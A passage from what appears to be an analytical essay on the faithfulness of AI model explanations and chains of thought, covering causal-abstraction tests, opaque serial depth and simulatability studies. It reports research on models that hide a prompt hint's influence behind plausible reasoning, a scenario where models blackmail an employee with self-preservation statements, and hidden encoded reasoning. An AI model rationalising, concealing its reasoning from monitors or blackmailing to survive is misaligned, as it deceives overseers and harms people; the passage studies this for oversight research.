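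The comparison suits only some of the rival explanations of networks. Momentum here is mass times velocity, so anyone can translate one version into the other without loss. The XOR formulas that differed only in swapping 0 and 1 can be translated in the same way, and it would be odd to call them rivals. But the formula with the redundant check describes a step that the other formula lacks. Researchers can also set a network's internal values directly, so they have many more ways to distinguish two accounts than if they could only observe its outputs.

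Pragmatists also have trouble distinguishing faithful explanations from merely useful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional heat maps, which highlight punctuation whenever the model is wrong, help users predict errors but misidentify what the model relied on. A pragmatist could reply that the maps fail when someone uses them to change the model's answer, but this reply works only if explanations must help users change the model's answers, not just predict its errors. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns that pragmatism can otherwise become an excuse for vagueness, in which researchers succeed on easy measures and avoid asking whether their explanations generalise.

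### Faithful to a degree

Proposals for defining the faithfulness of a text, as opposed to a circuit, draw on all three positions. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for measuring faithfulness in degrees because a critic can always show that a method fails an all-or-nothing standard. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model did.

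They suggested asking when a method is faithful enough to be useful. They proposed judging this separately for each model and task, since a method might work for film reviews but not for answering questions. It could also be judged for groups of similar inputs, or even single inputs, so that people could rely on an explanation for those inputs without trusting the method for all inputs.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, also write of "faithful enough" explanations, where the standard depends on what the explanation is for. They allow an explanation to use any terms, including the words that mattered, the concepts involved, or what would have changed the answer. In each case, faithfulness depends on whether the description is correct about the model. A heat map is less informative than a circuit, but it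 can still be correct about what it covers.

### Four conditions for a chain of thought

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. They divide this requirement into four conditions and illustrate some of them with a triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm.

- Causal relevance: each step has to matter. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
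- Causal dependence: the conclusion has to come from the reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the line. The written steps were then not the real reason for its answer.
- Completeness: the text has to include all the critical causes, though not every internal operation.
- Soundness: the reasoning should be correct by the relevant standards, such as logic or law.

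Barez and colleagues call the four conditions "jointly necessary", but also write that the last one, soundness, is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly. The second statement must be right, since a model that works out that 6 + 9 is 16 and reports this has faithfully reported its incorrect arithmetic.

Causal relevance can be tested in a chain of thought by editing a step and checking whether the answer changes, because the model writes the chain before it answers. But Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 after it had already answered 95, so editing that description could not have changed the answer. If the causal relevance condition applied to the words themselves, every explanation given after an answer would be unfaithful. The condition has to apply instead to the internal steps that the words describe, so testing it requires finding those steps in the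 network.

Whether an explanation is complete depends on the level of description. For example, whether the route for the size of the sum is a critical cause of the answer 95 depends on whether someone wants to know what the model computed or how it did so. The four conditions are a helpful list of ways an explanation can fail, but one has to choose a level before applying them.

### Stating the test

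*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how much can depend on such choices. It covers explanations that highlight parts of an input or score their importance. Two common tests of these explanations are sufficiency, which keeps only the highlighted words and checks whether the model's score holds up, and comprehensiveness, which deletes those words and checks whether the score falls. The paper proves that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

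For example, a hypothetical model gives a film review 0.6 if it contains "good" or "enjoyable", and adds 0.3 if it contains "recommended". A review with all three words scores 0.9.

| Highlighted word | Score with only this word | Score without this word |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| recommended | 0.3 | 0.6 |

"Good" is the better explanation by the first test because it preserves more of the score. "Recommended" is better by the second because deleting "good" changes nothing while "enjoyable" is still there. Highlighting a word could mean "this word was enough", which the first test checks, or "the score depended on this word", which the second test checks.

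Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves some details open. It becomes definite once someone states which comparisons to make, which model responses support the explanation, and how to combine the results. They argue that the purpose of the explanation should justify these choices.

Their test case is the notice in which US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points evenly, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the short history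 or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues show that purpose narrows the choice of test, but the law's purposes still leave more than one option here. Splitting the 4 points avoids counting them twice, which suits a notice meant to share out responsibility for the refusal, whereas a notice meant to help applicants correct errors should identify the changes that would help most.

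### Level, mapping and inputs

These proposals can be combined into one definition for explanations in words. A text is faithful relative to a level of description, a class of mappings and a range of inputs. To apply the definition, a researcher would:

1. read the text at the chosen level, turning it into an algorithm with definite variables and definite dependencies between them
2. look for a mapping, within the chosen class, that pairs those variables with parts of the network
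3. test whether matching interventions on the algorithm and the network have matching effects across the chosen inputs.

Faithfulness is then a matter of degree:

faithfulness(text; level, mappings, inputs) = the highest interchange intervention accuracy that any permitted mapping reaches

Permitting more mappings can raise the faithfulness score but never lower it. Adding inputs can only make a perfect score harder to reach. Moving to a coarser level removes variables, so the explanation has fewer chances to be wrong.

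The closest published scheme is in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which defines an interpretability task by a set of questions about the network, a class of permitted explanations and a measure of error. The error of an explanation e is its average over the questions q:

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

If the questions are interchange interventions and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, then the interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L. According to the paper, a network has no single correct explanation, but finding the best one is an "objective inference problem" once these three things are fixed. If two people agree on the task but disagree about an explanation's score, at least one of them is wrong.

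Choosing the explanation with the lowest error doesn't guarantee a unique one, because two explanations can tie. Asking fewer questions doesn't help either. Any explanation that answered all the original questions correctly will still answer the remaining ones correctly, and other explanations may now do so too.

### "I carried the one"

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation for 36 + 59 described the school method of carrying the 1 and then adding 3 + 5 + 1. A reasonable range of inputs for testing this explanation would be sums of two-digit numbers that the model answers in a single forward pass. A researcher might permit only linear mappings and require ablation to show that the matched region is necessary, since any correct method would match if the mappings were unrestricted.

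At the level of the sum, the text implies only that the model adds the two numbers, which is true whenever the model adds correctly. The same would hold if the model had written that it counted up from 36 in ones, because a description at this level leaves out the method.

The next level includes intermediate quantities, and here the text is partly right. The model did use 6 and 9 to find that the sum ends in 5. However, the school method has to distinguish 6 + 9 from 2 + 3, because only 6 + 9 produces a carry, and the feature for "the sum ends in 5" doesn't distinguish them. The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 contains that information, but nothing in the published account of the circuit uses it as a carry. The account also has no step corresponding to "3 + 5 + 1" and instead includes an estimate of the size of the whole sum.

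An interchange intervention could test this directly. A researcher would take the last-digit features from a run on 31 + 51 and insert them into the run on 36 + 59, leaving the size features alone. If the network computes a carry, as the school method does, it would answer 82, because last digits of 1 and 1 leave nothing to carry. The two-route account predicts 92, the number ending in 2 that best fits an estimate of about 92. This prediction leaves out the third route, of medium precision, which could complicate the result.

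The text is also wrong about the order of the steps. Carrying a 1 means finishing the ones column before the tens, but the model estimated the sum's size without first working out the last digit.

The "lossy, not false" verdict from Barez and colleagues fits the text's description of the last digit. It is too generous for the carry, because the text describes a step the model did not perform.

The explanation is tempting partly because it is true of arithmetic. 6 + 9 is 15, and the 1 belongs with the tens. Oh and Jin warn scientists against treating a faithful description of a model as a description of the world the model predicts. Here the risk is the reverse, because readers can easily mistake a correct account of addition for an account of how the model added.

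### Whether every text is faithful at some level

One objection is that the definition makes faithfulness too easy to achieve. Someone who wants to defend an explanation can choose a level so coarse that only the answer matters, permit mappings so flexible that any algorithm fits, or test so few inputs that a wrong explanation passes. For example, "I always answer 95" is accurate if the only input tested is 36 + 59. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework requires researchers to report their choice of task but doesn't stop them from choosing one that favours their preferred explanation.

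Reporting the level of description helps readers, but it would be better to choose the level before seeing the results, based on what the explanation is for. A customer who only wants to know that the model added the two prices can accept an explanation at the level of the sum. An engineer who wants to know when the model will make mistakes needs to know how it added them. Someone using the school method may forget a carry, but only in sums that have one. A model that combines a last digit with an estimate may be wrong by 10 whenever the estimate is poor, even if the sum has no carry. If the model works this way, the explanation "I carried the one" would mislead the engineer about when to expect mistakes.

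Purposes can conflict, as they do in the credit notices, and readers can have different ones, so the same explanation may be faithful enough for one reader and not for another. This is acceptable as long as the verdict includes the level of description. Without a level, the claim that an explanation is faithful is incomplete.

The wording of a text explanation also limits the choice of level at which to test it. A heat map can leave open whether a word was necessary or sufficient, but "I carried the one" mentions a carry. Testing it only at the level of the sum ignores the carry and treats it the same as "I added the numbers". A fair test should include the coarsest level at which every part of the text still has a meaning, which is usually how ordinary readers will understand it.

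Testing on new inputs rules out "I always answer 95", but not the school method of addition, which gives the right answer for every sum. To test an explanation that describes a correct method, the new inputs must be combined with interventions or include cases the model gets wrong.

Such tests are possible even for descriptions far removed from the arithmetic of the network. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, describe neurons as reasons for or against a conclusion, such as "this image shows a 3". They take a sample of images and give each one more weight the more strongly a neuron responds to it. If 3s make up a larger share of the weighted sample than of the original, the neuron counts as a reason for "3", with a strength of

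½ log(odds of a 3 in the weighted sample / odds in the original sample)

A strength of 2.36, which they give as an example, means that the weighting multiplies the odds by about 112.

They then intervened on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network stopped recognising the digit every time. This is weak evidence, since a large enough disturbance might spoil any answer. In a harder test, they took images of other digits, pushed the neurons that counted most strongly in favour of the chosen digit, and required the network to answer with that digit. This worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. A description in terms of reasons can therefore partly fail a test,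 so choosing that level of description doesn't guarantee success.

Another problem with the objection is that a text can be false at every relevant level, even when no single level is the true one. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem, originally from Lindsey and colleagues, with a hint in the prompt that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8 and led to 4. Inside the network, the model worked backwards from the hinted 4 and chose 0.8 because it would lead there.

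At the level of intermediate quantities, the derivation gets the numbers right but the direction of the reasoning wrong. At the level of inputs and outputs, it implies that the answer depended on the cosine, when it depended on the hint. The derivation also fails at the level of individual features, where the researchers saw the reversal. A defender could appeal only to the fact that the model answered 4, and at that level the derivation no longer explains anything. Realists, pluralists and pragmatists can all reject it, whatever they think about the two XOR formulas.

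Vague explanations are a harder problem for the definition. "I combined the two numbers" is true of Claude 3.5 Haiku at almost any level of description, and would also be true of the school method, the Clock and a memorised table. It would outscore a detailed explanation that was right about the last digit and the size estimate but wrong about how the model combined them. Yet most people would learn more from the detailed explanation. A faithfulness score therefore needs to be accompanied by a measure of how many other processes the explanation rules out.

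## Whether written reasoning supplies a sequence of steps

A model's chain of thought is part of its input when it produces an answer, unlike an explanation given afterward. The sentences might therefore be steps in the reasoning as well as a description of it. If so, a model that reasons in writing would have a definite sequence for an explanation to match, even though each forward pass is parallel.

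### How writing adds steps

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform one after another (its serial depth). Once the model writes a token, later passes take that token as input and start again from the first layer. A model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens can therefore pass information through up to 3,200 layers in a row.

Later passes read both the written words and the values the model stored from every layer at every earlier token. When the model writes "13" for the third side of a triangle, it may already have computed a rough estimate of the perimeter, and later passes can use that estimate although the text never mentions it. But an attention head in layer 10 can only read what the first nine layers produced. Each hidden step therefore moves up at least one layer, so in a 32-layer model any sequence of more than 32 steps has to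 go through written tokens.

*Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations that does not pass through anything people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives an algorithm for calculating an upper limit on this depth for a given network. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for what counts as readable. By that paper's measure, the depth of open-weight models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

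These limits restrict how long hidden reasoning can be, but not how important it is. A model can easily add 36 and 59, or work out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, in one forward pass. The measure is also valid only if the words mean what they appear to mean, which they would not if a model used innocent-looking sentences as a code.

### Parallel routes behind each word

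The tokens therefore form a real sequence, but a parallel computation produces each one. Barez and colleagues argue from this mismatch that a sequential text captures at most one of many pathways. They expect the mismatch to persist in larger models and under other training methods. Their most direct evidence is from *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024).

Dutta and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B puzzles about invented creatures, so that it could not rely on remembered facts. In one puzzle, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the question is whether Max is bright. The model writes that Max is a lempus, that lempuses are tumpuses, that Max is therefore a tumpus, and so on. At each step, the researchers looked for attention heads that raised the score of the right next word and traced where those heads got that word.

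Dutta and colleagues found that several attention heads, all in the second half of the network, wrote the same word at once. Some of the routes to these heads started from the question, others from sentences the model had already written, and a few from worked examples earlier in the prompt, where the same word had a different role. They concluded that the routes implement different algorithms.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Two heads that copy "tumpus" from different sentences may still use the same method. The researchers also traced the routes in a reduced model, in which they had replaced roughly half of the 1,024 heads with their average outputs, and they did not study the MLPs. Barez and colleagues credit the study with claiming that a chain of thought is at best a lossy projection of the computation, but the study's main text doesn't make that claim.

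The study partly supports the view that written reasoning supplies the steps. When the model had to draw an inference, such as that Max is a tumpus, more of the routes led back to its own earlier sentences, so it was using what it had written as well as the question. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar mixture in other work, in which a model works on the problem directly from the question while also following the written steps, and the two attempts converge in later layers. As in the Dallas example, an account of the written steps alone is incomplete but not false.

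### Cutting the text and planting errors

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them to test whether the models used the text. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had not relied on it. In an example that Barez and colleagues take from this work, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after the researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". Barez and colleagues attribute such results partly to the Hydra effect, in which one internal route replaces another.

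A simpler explanation is that the question was too easy to need a written step. This may also be why larger models depended less on their written reasoning in Lanham's tests, since they can answer more questions in a single pass. A model that doesn't depend on its written reasoning for an easy question may still need it for a problem that takes more serial steps than a single pass allows.

Planting errors in a model's reasoning can also give misleading results. Suppose a researcher changes the third side of the triangle from 13 to 16, and the model still answers 30. The model fails the test because it ignored a false statement it didn't write, but this doesn't show that its original chain, with the correct 13, was unfaithful. Conversely, a model could settle on an answer, invent a justification, and then copy the answer from the justification. It would pass the test because its answer would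 follow any change to the text, even though the text was a rationalisation.

Barez and colleagues also describe errors that the model made itself, rather than planted ones. For example, a model gives 16 for the third side and later uses 13 without comment. The written sequence leaves out a correction that the model must have made internally.

### Why a redundant step can look decorative

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested chains of thought one step at a time. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step, prompted the model to answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They call steps "decorative" if they make almost no difference to that probability.

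Altering one step is not enough to identify these, as Zhao, Sun and colleagues explain in a post about the work. Some steps work together, so the answer needs all of them. Others are alternatives, such as a calculation and a later check of it, and they overdetermine the answer since either is enough. Altering the check does not change the answer, because the calculation still supplies it.

They therefore tested each step twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with those steps altered too. The first test measures whether the step is necessary, and the second whether it is sufficient. With invented probabilities for the original answer, a check might give:

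| Earlier steps | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The score is the average size of the two differences, here 0.305. A researcher who ran only the first test would have dismissed a check that can prevent a wrong answer.

Even by this more generous measure, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on a benchmark of mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. These low-scoring steps were mostly intermediate calculations, scattered among steps that mattered.

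These shares are probably too high. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so an early step can score near zero just because the answer is still many steps away. Changing 169 to 171 halfway through the triangle problem might hardly affect an immediate guess at the perimeter, but it could lead to errors in every later line. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, as expected if distance from the answer lowers scores. They describe the score as a probe that may miss some causal pathways.

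Deleting steps is a better check. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains, most of its accuracy remained, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also trained a smaller model on shortened chains. Its average chain fell from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly what was left.)

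Whether a model uses a step also depends on internal states that readers can't see. The researchers found a direction in the residual stream that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. When they added this direction to the vectors of a step containing an error, one Qwen model followed the error in 55% of the cases where it had previously ignored it, compared with 4% for a random direction. The effect was much weaker in a Llama model, at 17.6%. The text was the same with and without the added direction, so reading it would not have shown which steps the model was using.

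### Letting the model rewrite its reasoning

Researchers who edit a model's reasoning by hand may insert text that the model would never write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, instead had the model continue from a chosen point many times and compared what followed. They used a fictional scenario in which models sometimes threaten to expose an employee's affair, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences that the researchers wrote to discourage blackmail had little effect on average, but sentences with the same meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

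Resampling also shows that deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. The answer can then stay the same even though the idea mattered. Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to intervene before an idea stopped reappearing, and measured its effect using only continuations in which it never returned.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four interventions and had almost no effect on the decision. This suggests that this striking stated motive did not drive the behaviour. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more, but this is less surprising, since a chain that never includes a plan to blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail for any reason.

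Resampling is good at finding where the reasoning could have gone differently, but it can also miss a step that the answer depends on. If the model calculates 13 in every continuation, there is no alternative to compare it with. Changing the 13 to another number tests whether later steps use it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) makes a related distinction between planning sentences, which start a calculation, and the calculations themselves, which may be necessary but already determined.

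In another experiment, Macar and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can influence its answer without revealing what influenced the reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For 40 questions, they selected a chain of thought that reached the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the chain, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

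The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the chain was kept, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had affected many small choices, including whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted chains. The sentences were real steps towards the answer, but the chain was incomplete as an explanation because it left out the hint's influence.

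### Dots instead of words

Tokens can help a model without describing any reasoning. According to Barez and colleagues, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed, particularly after training with detailed supervision.

The dots add something closer to extra workspace than to the extra "think time" that *Opening the Black Box* describes. Every token in the row is known in advance to be a dot, so the model could process the entire row in one forward pass. A hundred dots give a 32-layer model a hundred more positions at which to calculate, but still only 32 layers in sequence. For example, to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, the model could check a different set of three at each dot and combine the results in a later layer.

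A written sentence might improve a model's answer because of what the model computes at its token positions, regardless of what the sentence means. Deleting the sentence would then make the answer worse, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had used the stated reason. Changing the sentence's meaning while keeping its length the same helps to distinguish these two possibilities.

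### Vectors instead of words

An ordinary model selects one token at the end of each pass. A model using a continuous chain of thought feeds its final vector back in as the next input without selecting a token. Zhu and colleagues argued in 2025 that such a vector can hold several search paths at once.

Suppose a model has to find a route from A to F. A leads to B and C, B leads to D, C leads to E, and only E leads to F. A written chain might try A, B and D, reach a dead end, and start again with C. A continuous chain could represent B and C together after one step, D and E after two, and F after three. Its steps would have a definite order, but each would represent a set of places. The explanation "it went from A to C to E to F" would give the successful route but misdescribe the search, which would also have covered B and D.

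This arrangement also removes the limit on hidden sequences, because every repetition adds another full set of layers without producing a readable word. DiffusionGemma, a related case, is a language model that refines a block of text over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that the model's opaque serial depth is at most 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can read what passes between rounds, and 28.6 times if they cannot.

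### Comparing the text with internal states

Some researchers have started looking for the written reasoning inside the network. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein transferred features from a run with worked reasoning examples in the prompt into a run without them. This raised the probability of the right answer in a model with 2.8 billion weights, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. The useful information was spread across many features, so no small set of them corresponded to the reasoning.

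Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after a chain of thought. The two sets overlapped considerably, but the amount of overlap poorly predicted how much the shared features affected the answer. A case with above-average overlap had a 54% chance of also having an above-average effect when the researchers ablated the shared features (50% would mean no relationship). Some shared features that strongly affected the answer corresponded to concepts that never appeared in the text.

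The researchers treat a large effect as evidence that the chain is faithful. But they measured the features at the point where the model gives its answer, and only when both runs gave the same answer. Features that represent only "the answer is B" would be active in both runs and have a large effect, whatever the text contained.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tracked internal states as the text unfolded. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce later. They divided each chain of thought into phases and recorded how these words changed across phases and layers. In chains labelled faithful, the words stayed closer to the content of the question and increasingly related to checking, whereas words associated with explaining and reporting soon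 dominated in chains labelled unfaithful.

A classifier trained on these patterns separated chains labelled faithful from those labelled unfaithful with an average accuracy of about 74%, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better than methods that used only the text or a single internal state. But other people had assigned those labels, so the classifier's results depend on their assumptions about the process a chain should match.

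## Judging explanations by whether they predict behaviour

People can also judge an explanation by how well it lets an observer predict the model's output on other inputs, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability. This test doesn't require deciding which inner process the explanation should match. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. An observer who relies on the explanation will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If the model says they can't, the explanation has misled the observer, even though both answers are right.

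Judging explanations by whether they predict behaviour is a pragmatist's standard. It doesn't require a network to have one true reasoning process, nor does it require the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Two explanations that yield the same predictions count as equally good, whatever happens inside the network.

### Answer, explain, infer, check

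The first researchers to test language models' free-text explanations in this way were Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes related questions.
3. An observer uses the explanation to infer what the model would answer to each related question, or marks the question as unsettled.
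4. The model answers the related questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the observer's inferences.

In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. An observer would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't.

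Two measures summarise the results:

precision = right inferences / related questions that the explanation settles

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Suppose there are 10 related questions. An observer uses the explanation to infer the model's answers to 8 of them and gets 6 right, so precision is 6/8 = 0.75. Those 8 questions form 28 pairs. If the average similarity between the questions in a pair is 0.4, where 1 means identical, generality is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. An explanation about meat in general would usually score higher on generality than one about pork, because it applies to a wider range of questions.

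Observers often disagreed about whether an explanation was enough to predict the model's answer to another question. One explanation was that monkeys don't outlive humans because they live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some observers thought this was enough to predict the model's answer on whether turtles outlive sharks, since the model would compare lifespans, while others pointed out that the explanation gives no lifespan for either animal. Chen and colleagues therefore told observers to ask whether the explanation logically implies an answer, using common knowledge to fill any gaps. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. But a model that wrongly classified pigs as non-omnivores could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation, and the test would still count this as a failure.

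### The first results

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. On a second task, choosing which of two replies people preferred, GPT-4 replaced the human observers, and precision was about 86% for GPT-3.5 and about 92% for GPT-4. To check the method, the researchers made models defend the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect a bad explanation.

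The researchers found no clear difference between a chain of thought and an explanation written after the answer. They had expected the chain of thought to do better because the model uses it to reach its answer.

They also asked people to rate each explanation's plausibility, meaning its factual correctness and logical coherence. The correlation between plausibility and precision was at most 0.021, where 0 means no relationship. Noisy ratings can't explain this, because the raters' scores correlated with one another at about 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour more predictable.

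### Summaries and medical advice

No observer can predict the exact words of a paragraph a model writes, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each explanation into separate points and counts how many appear in the model's next output. If a model explains that a summary should give the key event and a quotation, an observer will expect both when the model summarises another article that contains both. A summary with the event but no quotation scores 0.5.

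GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of its news summaries had a precision of 0.81 when written before the summaries and 0.89 when written after. For medical suggestions, the figures were 0.51 and 0.59. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a skill more reliably than advice that depends on detailed knowledge. For example, the best advice for someone with chest pain during exercise may change completely if they mention that they recently started taking a caffeine supplement.

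The summary scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers told the model to keep these explanations abstract. Almost any competent summary includes the key event, so an observer could have predicted its inclusion without an explanation. The medical scores are also uncertain, because the software correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into points, compared with 96% of the news explanations.

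### The observer who sees no explanation

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers need a second set of predictions from an observer who sees the original question and answer but no explanation. The difference between the two is the explanation's gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The observer got 6 of the 8 settled questions right. If an observer without the explanation gets 5 right, the gain is 0.75 − 0.625 = 0.125. If that observer gets 7 right, the explanation made predictions less accurate, although its precision is still 0.75. Chen and colleagues did not include this comparison, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the precision came from the explanations.

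Hong and Roth (2026) made the comparison with 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* In the first phase, participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Either change may be partly due to participants considering the same questions twice.

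The participants' notes show how an explanation can mislead. GPT-4's explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so one participant reasonably but wrongly inferred that it would judge police work dangerous.

Language models acting as observers gained much more than people did, by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The stronger model already predicted well without explanations, so it had less room to improve. The observer models could decline to predict, and on one type of follow-up the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Part of its gain therefore probably came from declining less often. The observer models made the same prediction as the human participants only about 60% of the time, so they are doubtful substitutes for people here.

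The gain also depended on the follow-up questions. Explanations raised people's accuracy most, by 6 points, when the follow-up added background facts to the original question, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the follow-up.

### Eighteen models and their explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of patients, employees and other people, and asked for a binary judgement, such as whether the patient had heart disease. They also included dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models then predicted each model's answers to similar cases, first without that model's explanation and then with it. To keep the cases realistic, they took most of them from existing records, choosing pairs that differed in at most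 two features.

They divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and about 82% with them. The normalised gain, the share of errors that explanations removed, was therefore 9.55/27.5, or 35%. Across the 18 models, it ranged from 11% to 37%. The smallest models had the lowest gains, but beyond a modest size, gains did not consistently increase with model size.

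Part of this gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they too often predicted that a small change to the case would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% with explanations. Almost any good argument for the original answer might have had some of this effect.

Mayne and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table gives the normalised gain in each case, averaged over the three best models in each family.

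| Model family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations predicted their behaviour better in every family, and the researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that a model justifying a diagnosis draws on the same beliefs about heart disease that it uses to make diagnoses. Its justification will therefore tend to fit its other answers even if it has no access to how it reached that diagnosis.

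The columns are similar, with 88% to 95% of the gain remaining when a different network wrote the explanation. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes what happened inside the model it is about.

Another comparison also showed that explanations closer to a model's reasoning process can be less useful for predicting its behaviour. For the Qwen models, the short explanations for users helped predictors more than the chains of thought did, although the chains were part of how the models reached their answers. The chains were also more than five times as long, which may have made the useful parts harder to find.

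### Training for simulatability

Developers can also use prediction as a training goal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, worked mainly with questions that contained a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model, the simulator, read the chain of thought and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. If the simulator was wrong, the first model rewrote its chain to mention the cue's influence, making up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. The researchers then trained the model to produce the successful chains and avoid the misleading ones.

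The simulator's score combined how often it detected a cue's influence with how often it avoided false alarms. The headline improvement after training was 35 points, and the improvement ranged from 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator at first detected only 12% of the answers that a cue had changed. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases.

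One question asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, and the user suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion and agreed with it, but did not write that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's perspective, and gave the same answer as before. This makes its behaviour easier to predict, but the simulator's score would rise whether the model had learned to report its old way of reasoning or had learned a new one with an explicit step of deferring to the user. The second could have happened because the chain of thought comes before the answer.

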